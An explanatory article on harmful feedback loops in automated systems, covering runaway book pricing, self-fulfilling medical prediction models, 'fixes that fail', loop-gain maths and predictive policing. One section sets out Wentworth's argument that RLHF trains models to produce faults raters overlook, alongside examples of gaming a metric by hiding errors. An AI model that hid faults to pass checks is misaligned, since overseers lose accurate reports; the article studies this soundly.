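# Harmful feedback loops in automated optimisation, and how people interrupt them

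## What is a harmful feedback loop in an automated system?

In a feedback loop, a system's output affects its later input. Thermostats, cruise controls and power grids depend on such loops, and so do many of the programs that set prices, recommend news and approve loans. In an automated loop, a program repeatedly measures something and acts on the measurement, without a person approving each step. Most of these loops work as intended. A loop becomes harmful when its action does damage that the measurement misses, or when the damage leads the system to take more of the same action. The system then continues until it reaches a limit, an automatic stop trips or a person steps in.

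### Two booksellers and a book about flies

In spring 2011, a postdoc in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that the site listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The more expensive new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), a blog post that passed the story on.

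Amazon lets outside retailers set their prices with algorithms that take other sellers' prices into account (The Register, 2011). Eisen worked out what the two algorithms were doing by repeatedly reloading the page. Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

Suppose bordeebook lists its copy at $100. Profnath's program sets its price at 0.9983 times that, or $99.83, and bordeebook's program then sets its price at 1.270589 times profnath's, or $126.84. Each full exchange multiplies bordeebook's price by about 1.268, so after *n* exchanges it is 100 × 1.268ⁿ dollars.

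| Exchanges completed | bordeebook's price, from a start of $100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | $127 |
| 10 | about $1,080 |
| 20 | about $11,600 |
| 30 | about $125,000 |
| 40 | about $1.35 million |
| 50 | about $14.6 million |
| 52 | about $23.4 million |

At one exchange a day, a price starting at $100 would take about seven and a half weeks, or just over 52 exchanges, to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 that Eisen reported. The starting price is an assumption, because Eisen found the listing when the climb was already far along. The final rise, from $2,198,177.95 to the peak, doesn't depend on that assumption. It is a factor of 10.78, which is 1.268 to the tenth power.

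The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's copy dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Eisen took this to mean that somebody had finally noticed. The new prices stood in the same ratio as the old ones, so bordeebook's rule was apparently still running, and a change on profnath's side had been enough to bring both prices down.

Each rule seems reasonable by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere if an order came in, so it charged a margin on top of the going price and counted on its long record of good ratings to attract buyers. Prices rose because the product of the two factors was greater than 1. With profnath's factor at 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17 per cent would have pushed both prices up, and neither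 program checked whether the result was sensible. The harm was slight, since the two sellers only priced themselves out of any plausible sale, but the same arithmetic applies where the growing quantity does more damage.

### The parts of the loop

Every loop of this kind has a measurement, a rule, an action and a part of the world that the action changes. The loop closes when the system measures that part of the world again. For bordeebook, the measurement was profnath's listed price, the rule was "multiply by 1.270589", the action was posting the result, and the part of the world was the Amazon page. There, profnath's program read the new price and reacted to it, so bordeebook's next measurement depended partly on its own last action. One trip round the loop is a *cycle*. The action the system takes in each cycle is its *intervention*. An *interruption* occurs when a person or a separate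 device halts or overrides the loop.

Each program measured a rival's price rather than what its owner cared about, which was presumably profit. A *proxy* is a quantity that a system measures and acts on in place of what its operators care about. A rival's price is normally a decent proxy for what a book will sell for, but it stopped being one when the rival's price came to depend on the seller's own. Neither rule took into account the used copies listed at $35.54 on the same page, whose price would have been a better guide because it was an *outside measurement*, meaning data that the loop's own actions do not influence.

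*Loop gain* is the factor by which one cycle multiplies a disturbance. If an employee of bordeebook had raised the price by a dollar by hand, the next cycle would have turned that dollar into $1.27 and the one after it into $1.61. Feedback that enlarges a disturbance is *positive feedback*. *Negative feedback* reduces a disturbance, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room until the room reaches the set temperature. In a loop with no delay and no change of sign, a disturbance grows if the gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Loops with delays or limits need a more careful test.

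"Positive" and "negative" describe a feedback loop's direction, not whether its result is good or bad, but people don't always use the terms this way. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey that uses "negative feedback loop" for a loop in which prison cuts people off from finance and so makes them more likely to reoffend. In the engineering sense, that loop is positive because it amplifies. Engineers also build positive feedback into some devices on purpose, including signal amplifiers.

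### Repetition, amplification and persistence

People describe quite different failures as an automated system "spiralling", and the differences matter to anyone who has to decide when to step in.

*Repetition* is the simplest way for harm to build up without a working feedback loop. Suppose an irrigation controller's moisture sensor is broken and always reads "dry", so the controller pours 1,000 litres every morning on a field that is already wet. After thirty days the field has received 30,000 litres and the crop may be dead, but the daily amount never increased. Feedback has stopped working because the sensor no longer registers the effect of the watering.

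With *amplification*, each act makes the next one larger. The price of the fly book rose by $27 in the first cycle from $100, by about $230 in the tenth, and by about $5 million in the last one before the peak. Delay does far more harm in such a loop. At a gain of 1.268, the price doubles roughly every three cycles, so a seller who checked the page three days before the peak would have found a price about half as high. By contrast, stopping the irrigation controller three days earlier saves 3,000 litres whether the fault has lasted a week or a year.

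*Persistence* means that the harmful state outlasts its trigger, even if the harm isn't growing. Suppose a fraud filter blocks all card payments to a small shop after one false alarm, and lifts the block only after a run of honest payments. The bank corrects the false alarm the same afternoon, but the block stays because the shop can't receive the payments needed to lift it. The same thing can happen to computer services in a retry storm, when clients keep resending unanswered requests and the resends alone keep the servers overloaded.

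Only amplification is *runaway* in the strict sense, which means growth by positive feedback that continues until a physical limit or something outside the loop stops it. The patterns can combine. For example, a retry storm may begin with amplification and then persist at a steady level, and someone who first looks at it then will see only the steady level.

### Where a decision feeds back

The book prices involved two simple rules and one number, but many automated decisions now come from machine learning, in which a program fits a prediction rule to past data. The output of such a system can return to it by several routes. Pagan and colleagues sorted these routes by following a decision about a person from start to finish. The system draws an individual from a population. That individual has some real attribute, such as the ability to repay a loan, which the system cannot observe. It has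 only recorded features, such as a credit score, and later an outcome, such as repayment or default. Pagan and colleagues treat both as imperfect proxies for the attribute. A model predicts the outcome from the features, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. The decision can then affect any of the earlier stages, which gives five classes of loop.

| Class of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
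|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system at all | A voice assistant works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it, so later training data contain even fewer of them |
| Individual | The person's real attributes | A news recommender shifts its readers' opinions |
| Feature | The recorded data about the person | A lender grants a loan, the borrower repays it, and the credit score rises |
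| ML model | The data that train the next version of the model | A hiring program learns only about the skills of candidates whom the firm hired |
| Outcome | The result that the system set out to predict | A lender charges a "risky" borrower more interest, which makes default likelier |

Pagan and colleagues checked the scheme against 24 papers on automated decisions and could classify every example. Several loops can run at once, and lending can show all five. Individual and feature loops also have what the paper calls adversarial versions, in which people adapt to the decision rule on purpose. A student who learns more mathematics to meet a college's entry standard changes a real attribute, while one who only drills for the entrance test changes a feature and makes the college's proxy less accurate. The fly book comes closest to a feature loop, because its posted price changed every day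 while its worth to a biologist stayed the same.

The authors also simulated each class on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users, which recommended one item to anyone whose predicted interest in it exceeded one half. In the sampling case, two groups began with 496 and 504 users, and the larger group was less interested in the item on average. Users who received no recommendation left, and a newcomer's chance of belonging to either group equalled that group's current share of users. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, and it remained at that size.

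The feature loop corrected an error instead. The platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its recommendations produced new data on what people clicked, and after 50,000 steps the error had gone. Because the researchers chose how their simulated users behaved, these runs show what each class of loop can do, but not how often it does it. They still show that feedback in a decision system need not make things worse. Both loops settled, one in a state that few people would choose and the other in a better state than it started from. Pagan and colleagues argue that the important question is where a loop ends up, rather than whether its feedback is positive or negative.

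### Wiener's warning about speed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the human side of the problem long before anyone trained a recommender. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. The boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away, and the water is about to drown him when the master returns. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

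Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The broom and the factory are both cases of repetition, since no bucket need be larger than the one before. In both, a proxy (water carried, bottles made) has also replaced the real aim. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

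Arthur Samuel, who had written the IBM checkers program that Wiener discussed, objected in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the odd malfunction, produces nothing that people have not put in. He seems not to have changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a set of comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel called that paper on the whole a "level-headed assessment" and contrasted it with some of Wiener's later ones, such as the 1960 article. Samuel was right that the danger does not require a will, and the booksellers' programs support him, since each did exactly what its owner had specified. But most of Wiener's argument still holds, because nobody had put in the figure of 1.268. It arose from two instructions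 whose writers may never have heard of each other, and a curious biologist had to watch for several days to find it.

Wiener's main point was that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, even if they can eventually understand any machine they build. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall and brakes may still hit it. Human action, he wrote, is itself a feedback action, so being able to stop a machine is of little use without timely information that it needs stopping. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position.

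The booksellers were in roughly that condition. The loop ran only once a day and they could have changed their prices on any day, yet it continued for at least ten more cycles after the price passed two million dollars. At one cycle a second, the whole climb from $100 would have taken 52 seconds.

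## How can every step look successful while the harm grows?

The booksellers could have ended their loop on any day by looking at the page. In other loops, an operator can check the figures after every cycle and see steady improvement while the system does more and more damage. This can happen because the measurement leaves out the harm, because the intervention produces the data that seem to show that it works, or because the benefit comes immediately and the harm comes later or elsewhere.

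### The measurement leaves the harm out

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, by the AI researcher John Wentworth (2022), includes a thought experiment about a software executive who worries about the number of errors in the company's product. The executive pays developers a bonus for changes that lower the rate of error messages on a dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that raise it. Developers can earn the bonus by repairing faults, or by removing the code that reports them so that the program fails silently.

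Suppose customers run into 100 faults a day and all 100 appear on the dashboard. The developers repair 20 faults and silence another 50. The dashboard now shows 30, a fall of 70 per cent, while customers still run into 80. If the developers had repaired 60 and silenced 10, customers would run into only 40, but the dashboard would still show 30, so the executive couldn't tell the two outcomes apart from the dashboard.

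Each change lowers the count, so each one looks like progress. But the harm can grow because people don't repair faults they can't see, and later faults in the silenced code stay hidden too. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Wentworth argues that selection is enough, because if managers reward low counts, habits that produce low counts spread, whatever the developers think they are doing. The irrigation controller had a similar blind spot, but its sensor broke by accident, whereas here people make the count unreliable by trying to improve it.

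Wentworth quotes a list by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, that pairs easily measured goals with the harder goals they stand in for. For example, reducing reported crimes stands in for preventing crime, but a police force can reduce reported crimes by making crimes harder to report.

### The intervention produces the data that confirm it

A measurement can also include the harm and improve because of it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer clinic that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the clinic to use less of it, so the clinic decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers use past records to fit a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate.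 Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so the model predicts poor survival for them and the clinic stops giving them radiotherapy.

Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The clinic has withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients who benefited and kept it for those who don't.

The clinic then checks the model with a standard score, the *AUC* (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The patient counts below are invented.

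| | Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 15 | 75 | 0.74 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of two fractions, as the paper's 2023 preprint shows. These are the share of survivors who had been given the good prognosis and the share of the dead who had been given the bad one. Before the change, both were 60 out of 100, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards, they are 60 out of 75 (0.80) and 85 out of 125 (0.68), so the AUC rises to 0.74 even though 25 more people have died.

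The formal version uses *X* for the patient's group, *Y* = 1 for survival, and *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ for the outcomes with and without treatment. The model *f* gives each group a probability of survival, and the new policy treats a group only if *f*(*x*) exceeds a threshold λ. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call the model with its threshold *self-fulfilling* if the AUC under the new policy is at least as high as under the old one. They call the model *harmful* to a group if that group's chance of survival is lower under the new policy. Suppose the clinic used to treat everyone, the mix of patients stays the same, and the new policy withdraws treatment from group *x*. The model is then harmful to that group exactly when

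P(*Y*₁ = 1 | *X* = *x*) > P(*Y*₀ = 1 | *X* = *x*),

that is, when the treatment was helping them. In this setting the same inequality also guarantees that the AUC rises. The patients who lose the treatment already had the worse prognosis, so making their survival worse still widens the gap that the AUC measures. How accurate the model was beforehand doesn't enter into it.

A rising AUC isn't always bad news. Its meaning depends on whom the clinic treated before and whom it treats now, which van Amsterdam and colleagues set out case by case:

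| Whom the new policy treats | Whom the old policy treated | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The proofs cover only a simple setting, with two groups and an old policy that treated everybody or nobody. Simulations in the same paper also produced harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even though the treatment was beneficial on average and its effects were not extreme. The paper doesn't report a clinic where this happened, but doctors do use prognostic scores this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

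A different check, *calibration*, which compares predicted rates with observed ones, would have revealed the problem at first. The model predicted 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 15 per cent survived. However, people often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model on recent data. The retrained model would predict 15 per cent, which is correct for patients who get no radiotherapy, so the calibration check would no longer reveal the problem.

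Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe such a loop using illustrative figures. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, to anyone with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. The model predicts 9 per cent for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0 per cent. Balcarcel and colleagues call the cycle self-amplifying, but the hospital already excludes every such patient in the first round, and retraining only makes the prediction more extreme. Deaths accumulate as the hospital keeps excluding these patients. The number in each round would rise only if retraining also pushed other groups below 10 per cent. Even if it didn't, the exclusion could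 outlast its original justification, because nobody would find out if better ECMO technology could now save these patients.

The same paper describes the opposite error. A model predicts that a patient with sepsis will soon have a dangerous drop in blood pressure, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the drop never comes. The prediction then looks like a false alarm in the records. Effective treatment therefore makes the model seem less accurate, and a hospital that judges it by accuracy might switch it off.

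It is hard to establish how often self-fulfilling predictions do harm in hospitals, because acting on a prediction can destroy the evidence needed to test it. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, an article on predicting recovery from coma, gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old who remains unconscious after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect a very poor recovery, his family agrees to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may have been a good one, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* extends the point to patients who would have died anyway, where acting on the prediction didn't change the outcome but still removed the chance to test it.

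The best available substitute is expert opinion. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* reports on 2,391 people who were comatose after resuscitation, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Thirty-eight experts reviewed those deaths and believed that 913 of the patients (63.8 per cent) had had some chance of recovery. The chance may have been small, and the experts were guessing what would have happened if life support had continued. Still, it is hard to treat all of these deaths as proof that recovery was impossible, given what the experts concluded.

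A model's score on patients with known outcomes is a poor guide to its predictions for patients whose outcomes are hidden. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients, 1,429 of whom had outcomes hidden by treatment decisions or by other fatal complications. Models with similar AUCs on the known outcomes could give substantially different probabilities for the hidden ones. An earlier study, *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), found that for 19.6 per cent of the sample, one model put the chance of recovery at 1 per cent or less and another put it above 10 per cent.

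*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers can reduce the problem by giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. To do this, they need a record of which outcomes those were and enough patients who received treatment despite a poor prognosis. The same difficulty arises in predictive policing, where patrols record more crime in the places a program sends them.

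### The benefit comes first and the harm comes later

Sometimes the measurement does register the harm, but too late for anyone to connect it with its cause. Researchers in system dynamics, a field that Jay Forrester founded at MIT in the 1950s, call one version of this "fixes that fail". Peter Senge popularised the pattern in his management book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). It has four steps:

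1. A problem appears, and someone applies a fix.
2. The fix works, and the problem quickly shrinks. This is negative feedback with a short delay.
3. The fix also has a side effect that makes the original problem worse, but only after a longer delay.
4. The problem returns, and since the fix worked last time, people apply more of it. This closes a second loop, with positive feedback.

In an invented factory, a scheduling program must keep monthly output on target. Whenever breakdowns stop production, the program cancels the same number of hours of routine maintenance and runs the machines instead. Each cancelled hour causes an hour and a half of breakdowns the next month. In the first month, breakdowns total 10 hours, so the program cancels 10 hours of maintenance and output is on target. Over the next four months, breakdowns rise to 15, 22.5, 33.8 and 50.6 hours, and output is on target every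 time. In the sixth month they reach 76 hours, but the factory schedules only 60 hours of maintenance a month, so the program can't cancel enough and output falls short for the first time.

The monthly report was right that each cancellation protected that month's output, and in this respect the program differs from the developers who silenced error messages. But the report attributes the hours gained this month to the program and next month's breakdowns to the machines. The loop gain here is 1.5, meaning each cancelled hour causes 1.5 hours of later breakdowns. If it caused only 0.8 hours, the losses would shrink each month and the fix would be tolerable.

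Stopping also looks bad. If a manager restores maintenance in the fourth month, the factory loses 34 hours of production that month, its first shortfall since the program took over. The next month has no breakdowns, but anyone who judges by the monthly figure will blame the manager for the shortfall, even though she has ended the underlying problem.

The harm can also fall on something that nobody is measuring. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which solved a real problem by making engines run more smoothly. The lead harmed people, but the harm took a long time to appear, and no laboratory test of engines would have found it. Finding it would have required a large-scale test lasting decades, and public use of the petrol in effect served as that test.

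### Wentworth's argument about trial and error

Wentworth uses such cases in a broader argument about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. His target is the belief that engineers can solve it as they solve most problems, by building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trial and error corrects only the faults that it reveals.
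2. Where it works for AI, people will probably survive the arrival of very capable systems, because they will see the problems and fix them, or at least avoid making them worse.
3. The worlds in which AI kills people are therefore mostly worlds where trial and error fails, and safety researchers should concentrate on those.
4. Choosing systems for the absence of visible faults removes some faults and leaves others that are harder to see.
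5. A method that works this way can therefore improve the results of every round while removing the warning signs of a later disaster.

Wentworth applies the fourth premise to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model give more of the kinds they rate highly. If raters overlook a fault in an answer, it scores as well as a sound one. He argues that because people systematically overlook some kinds of mistake, training favours those mistakes, even in a model that isn't very capable. For this reason, he calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods.

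He adds that trial and error doesn't show people which questions to ask. Someone who gets an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator may find that it works perfectly, and never think to ask whether it is easy to turn into a bomb. Asking a second AI system for advice helps only if people can check the advice. A medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder could not easily tell which adviser was right if one said the powder would explode and another said it was for a ritual.

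The first premise is close to a definition. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which Wentworth supports with analogies rather than measurements. One reader objected in the comments that the argument treats trial and error as either working or failing. The reader wrote that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and that if success is a matter of degree, the fixes may make the difference between failure and success. The invented dashboard supports this objection, because repairing 60 faults and silencing 10 leaves customers far better off, even though the method hides faults. Wentworth answered that ordinary commercial pressure will deal with the faults customers can see, so extra research on RLHF would matter only in the few cases where that pressure falls just short. He and the reader disagreed about how common those cases are, and neither had data on it.

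Another commenter pointed out that societies already cope with organisations that hide their problems. A company that deceives itself for long enough loses customers and closes, its staff find other jobs, and courts and voters deal with some of the rest. This higher-level trial and error has a good record, but it depends on having many separate organisations whose failures are small enough for everyone else to survive. In a further reply, someone doubted that a single powerful AI system would have that kind of diversity internally.

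The most practical reply was that researchers can often restate a problem so that trial and error works on it, for instance by building small test cases that expose the hidden fault. Wentworth agreed, calling this one of the main approaches and the central reason to value interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. His warning about hidden faults still holds, but this weakens any suggestion that trial and error is hopeless, since people can improve what it reveals.

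### Would the measurement have fallen if the intervention had done harm?

To tell real success from apparent success, the operator can ask before starting the loop whether the measure would get worse if the harm occurred. The clinic's AUC would not, because it rises when patients with fast-growing tumours die. The number of survivors would, since it falls from 100 to 75. The factory's monthly output does not get worse until the sixth month, so the period of measurement has to be longer than the delay before the harm appears.

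The operator should also ask whether the measurement would have risen if the intervention had helped. The sepsis model's accuracy fails this test because it drops when the treatment works.

Even a good measurement needs a comparison. If the clinic had started using a better drug in the same month as the model, total survival might have risen despite the 25 extra deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a *cluster randomised trial*, in which researchers randomly choose which groups of doctors get the model, then compare the survival of all their patients. With the invented figures, about 50 per cent of patients would survive where doctors had no model and about 37.5 per cent where they did. Balcarcel and colleagues accept that such trials are the gold standard but say they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

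Some versions of the test take much less work. The software executive could ask someone to put a known fault into a test copy of the program and see whether the error count goes up. If it doesn't, the fall from 100 to 30 is no evidence that customers are better off.

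## When does a loop run away, and when does it settle?

The factory's breakdowns grew because the loop gain was 1.5. At 0.8, they would have shrunk. One short equation covers both cases. With some additions, it also describes police patrols assigned using records from earlier patrols, and prediction models retrained on data they have influenced.

### A loop in one equation

Let *x*(*t*) be the amount of harm in cycle *t*. Each cycle multiplies it by the loop gain *g*, and something outside the loop adds a fixed amount *b*:

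*x*(*t* + 1) = *g* · *x*(*t*) + *b*.

To solve this, look for a value *x\** that a cycle leaves unchanged. Setting *x\** = *g* · *x\** + *b* gives *x\** = *b*/(1 − *g*), as long as *g* isn't 1. Each cycle multiplies the distance from *x\** by *g*, so

*x*(*t*) = *x\** + *g*ᵗ · (*x*(0) − *x\**).

If *g* lies between 0 and 1, the distance shrinks and the loop settles at *x\** wherever it started. If *g* is above 1, the distance grows and the loop runs away. If *g* is exactly 1, the formula for *x\** is undefined and *x* climbs steadily, following *x*(*t*) = *x*(0) + *b* · *t*. The irrigation controller's total works this way, since each morning adds the same 1,000 litres.

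Suppose that ordinary wear now adds 10 hours of factory breakdowns every month, and ignore for the moment that the program will run out of maintenance to cancel.

| Month | Breakdown hours, gain 0.8 | Gain 1 | Gain 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 30 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 33.6 | 50 | 131.9 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 100 | 1,133 |
| 20 | 49.4 | 200 | about 66,500 |

A loop that settles can still do a lot of harm. At a gain of 0.8, breakdowns level off at 50 hours a month, five times what wear alone would cause. They would level off at 100 hours with a gain of 0.9, and at 1,000 hours with a gain of 0.99.

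The booksellers' loop had no *b*. If the product of their two factors had been below 1, both prices would have fallen towards zero, and at exactly 1 they would have stayed where they started. No pair of factors could have brought the prices to the book's actual value, because the loop received no information about that value.

### Delay can turn a correction into an oscillation

The gain can also be negative, which means the loop corrects an error so strongly that it overshoots. At −0.5, each overshoot is half the size of the last and the loop settles, while at −1.5 the swings grow. Delay can also make the swings grow, even when each correction is a sensible size.

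Take an invented greenhouse that suddenly becomes 10 degrees too warm. In each cycle, its controller removes 80 per cent of the error it reads. With up-to-date readings, the error falls to 2 degrees, then 0.4, then 0.08. Now suppose that the readings arrive two cycles late, so that

error(*t* + 1) = error(*t*) − 0.8 · error(*t* − 2).

| Cycle | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
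| Degrees too warm (+) or too cold (−) | +10 | +10 | +2 | −6 | −15.6 | +0.4 | +21.5 | +10.9 | −32.0 |

The controller does nothing for two cycles because its readings date from before the fault. It then cools the greenhouse correctly, but keeps cooling for two more cycles in response to old readings of 10 degrees. The greenhouse becomes 15.6 degrees too cold, then 21.5 too warm, then 32 too cold.

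When readings are two cycles old, the swings die out only if the controller corrects less than about 62 per cent of the error it reads. With fresh readings, it could correct by almost twice the error and still settle. An operator who can't shorten the delay can therefore make the loop safer by having it correct a smaller share of the error each cycle.

### What ends the growth

Real quantities can't keep growing like the last column of the factory table for long. At a gain of 1.5, breakdowns reach 81 hours in the fourth month, but the factory schedules only 60 hours of maintenance. The program cancels all 60, which causes 90 hours of breakdowns the next month, and wear adds another 10. From then on, the program cancels all maintenance every month, so breakdowns stop growing but stay at their maximum of 100 hours, and production stays 40 hours short.

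A loop can also settle because it runs out of what it needs to keep growing. For example, if everyone has a faulty program that forwards a message to an average of 1.5 randomly chosen people the first time it arrives, the gain starts at 1.5. Once a third of the population has the message, only two-thirds of the forwarded copies reach someone new, so the gain falls to 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, and later waves get smaller. By the standard formula for epidemics, the message stops after reaching about 58 per cent of people.

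Opposing feedback can end growth earlier. Suppose a trading program's purchases push up a price, and the rise makes the program buy more. The higher price may also attract sellers, and the climb stops when their sales offset the extra buying. But an opposing reaction that comes late can add its own swing, as in the greenhouse.

### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing programs use past crime records to decide where to send officers. The officers record the crime they discover where they patrol, and the programs use those records for the next decision. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this loop as an urn of coloured balls, a common device in probability theory.

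Their precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. Each red ball in the urn stands for a recorded crime in A, and each black ball for one in B. Every day goes as follows:

1. The program draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols A if the ball was red and B if it was black.
3. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
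4. If the officer discovers one, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

The program's aim is to give each area the same share of patrols as it has of crime.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, each should get half the patrols, but the share going to A settles at a random value, and further data does not correct it. That value follows a *beta distribution*, a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, A's final share averages 60 per cent and is usually within about five percentage points of that. The gain in the linear equation is 1, so on average an early imbalance neither grows nor fades.

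Now suppose that the true rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. A's correct share is 10/21, or 0.476. If *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of balls and λ_A and λ_B the crime rates, the chance that the next new ball is red is

*n*_A λ_A / (*n*_A λ_A + *n*_B λ_B).

With equal numbers of balls this gives 0.476, the right answer. But once A's share of the urn reaches 0.476, A gets fewer patrols as well as fewer discoveries per patrol, and its share of new balls drops to 0.452. The program counts the difference in crime twice, once through what the officer finds and again through where it sends the officer. Only shares of 0 and 1 can persist, and Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the urn ends up sending every patrol to B.

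That result describes what happens if the process runs forever, and at these rates the drift is extremely slow. The number of red balls grows roughly as the 10/11th power of the number of black ones. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, the number of black balls would have to grow about 86-fold before A's share fell to 40 per cent. One officer who finds a crime about every ten days would need more than 350 years to reach that point. The drift is faster when the crime rates differ more. It is also faster when the program discards old records, because the urn is then smaller and each new ball changes the shares more.

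Ensign and colleagues simulated such a case with data on drug crime in Oakland. One neighbourhood had 609 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 new ones a day, and another had 379 past incidents and an estimated 2.82 new ones a day. In proportion to those daily rates, the first should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. They gave each ball in the urn a 1 per cent chance of disappearing per round, and over 1,000 simulated days the first neighbourhood's share of patrols moved towards 100 per cent. They report similar results when balls do not disappear.

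### What residents' reports change

Police records also include crimes that residents report, and those can come from an area with no patrol. They are an outside measurement as long as the patrols don't influence them. Ensign and colleagues give discoveries a weight *w*_d and reports a weight *w*_r, which add up to 1, and assume that both occur at the true crime rates. Area A's long-run share is then

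*x\** = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λ\*κ ).

Here λ\* is A's correct share, and κ compares the total weight of reports with the weighted difference in discoveries:

κ = *w*_r (λ_A + λ_B) / ( *w*_d (λ_B − λ_A) ).

For rates of 10 and 11 per cent with equal weights, κ = (0.5 × 0.21)/(0.5 × 0.01) = 21. The formula gives A a share of 11 − √(121 − 10) = 0.464, close to the correct 0.476. If reports carry 5 per cent of the weight, κ falls to about 1.105 and A's share falls to 0.290.

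| Weight of residents' reports | A's long-run share (correct value: 0.476) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.090 |
| 5% | 0.290 |
| 20% | 0.430 |
| 50% | 0.464 |
| 100% | 0.476 |

Even a small weight on reports prevents the complete runaway, because A's residents keep adding red balls when no officer comes. Reports can't remove the error entirely unless the program ignores discoveries, as Ensign and colleagues stress, but at equal weights the error may be modest. For the two Oakland neighbourhoods, the formula sends 59.9 per cent of patrols to the first one instead of 56.7. The reports themselves are a larger source of doubt, since there is considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime.

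### Correcting the input

The proposed remedy is to drop some discoveries before they reach the urn. When the officer finds a crime, the program draws a second ball and records the crime only if its colour differs from the first ball's. Suppose A receives 90 per cent of patrols and both areas have the same crime rate λ. A discovery in A stays in the records with probability 0.1, and one in B with probability 0.9. New red balls arrive at a rate of 0.9 × λ × 0.1 and new black ones at 0.1 × λ × 0.9, which are equal. If the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, new red and black balls arrive in the ratio 10 to 11 however patrols are currently divided, and the share of red balls moves towards 0.476.

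The correction applies only to discoveries, because the program doesn't choose where residents report crimes. It also wastes data, discarding 82 per cent of what the officer finds in the 90-to-10 example. A program could instead keep every discovery but give less weight to those from areas with more patrols. Ensign and colleagues describe this as the equivalent method from survey sampling.

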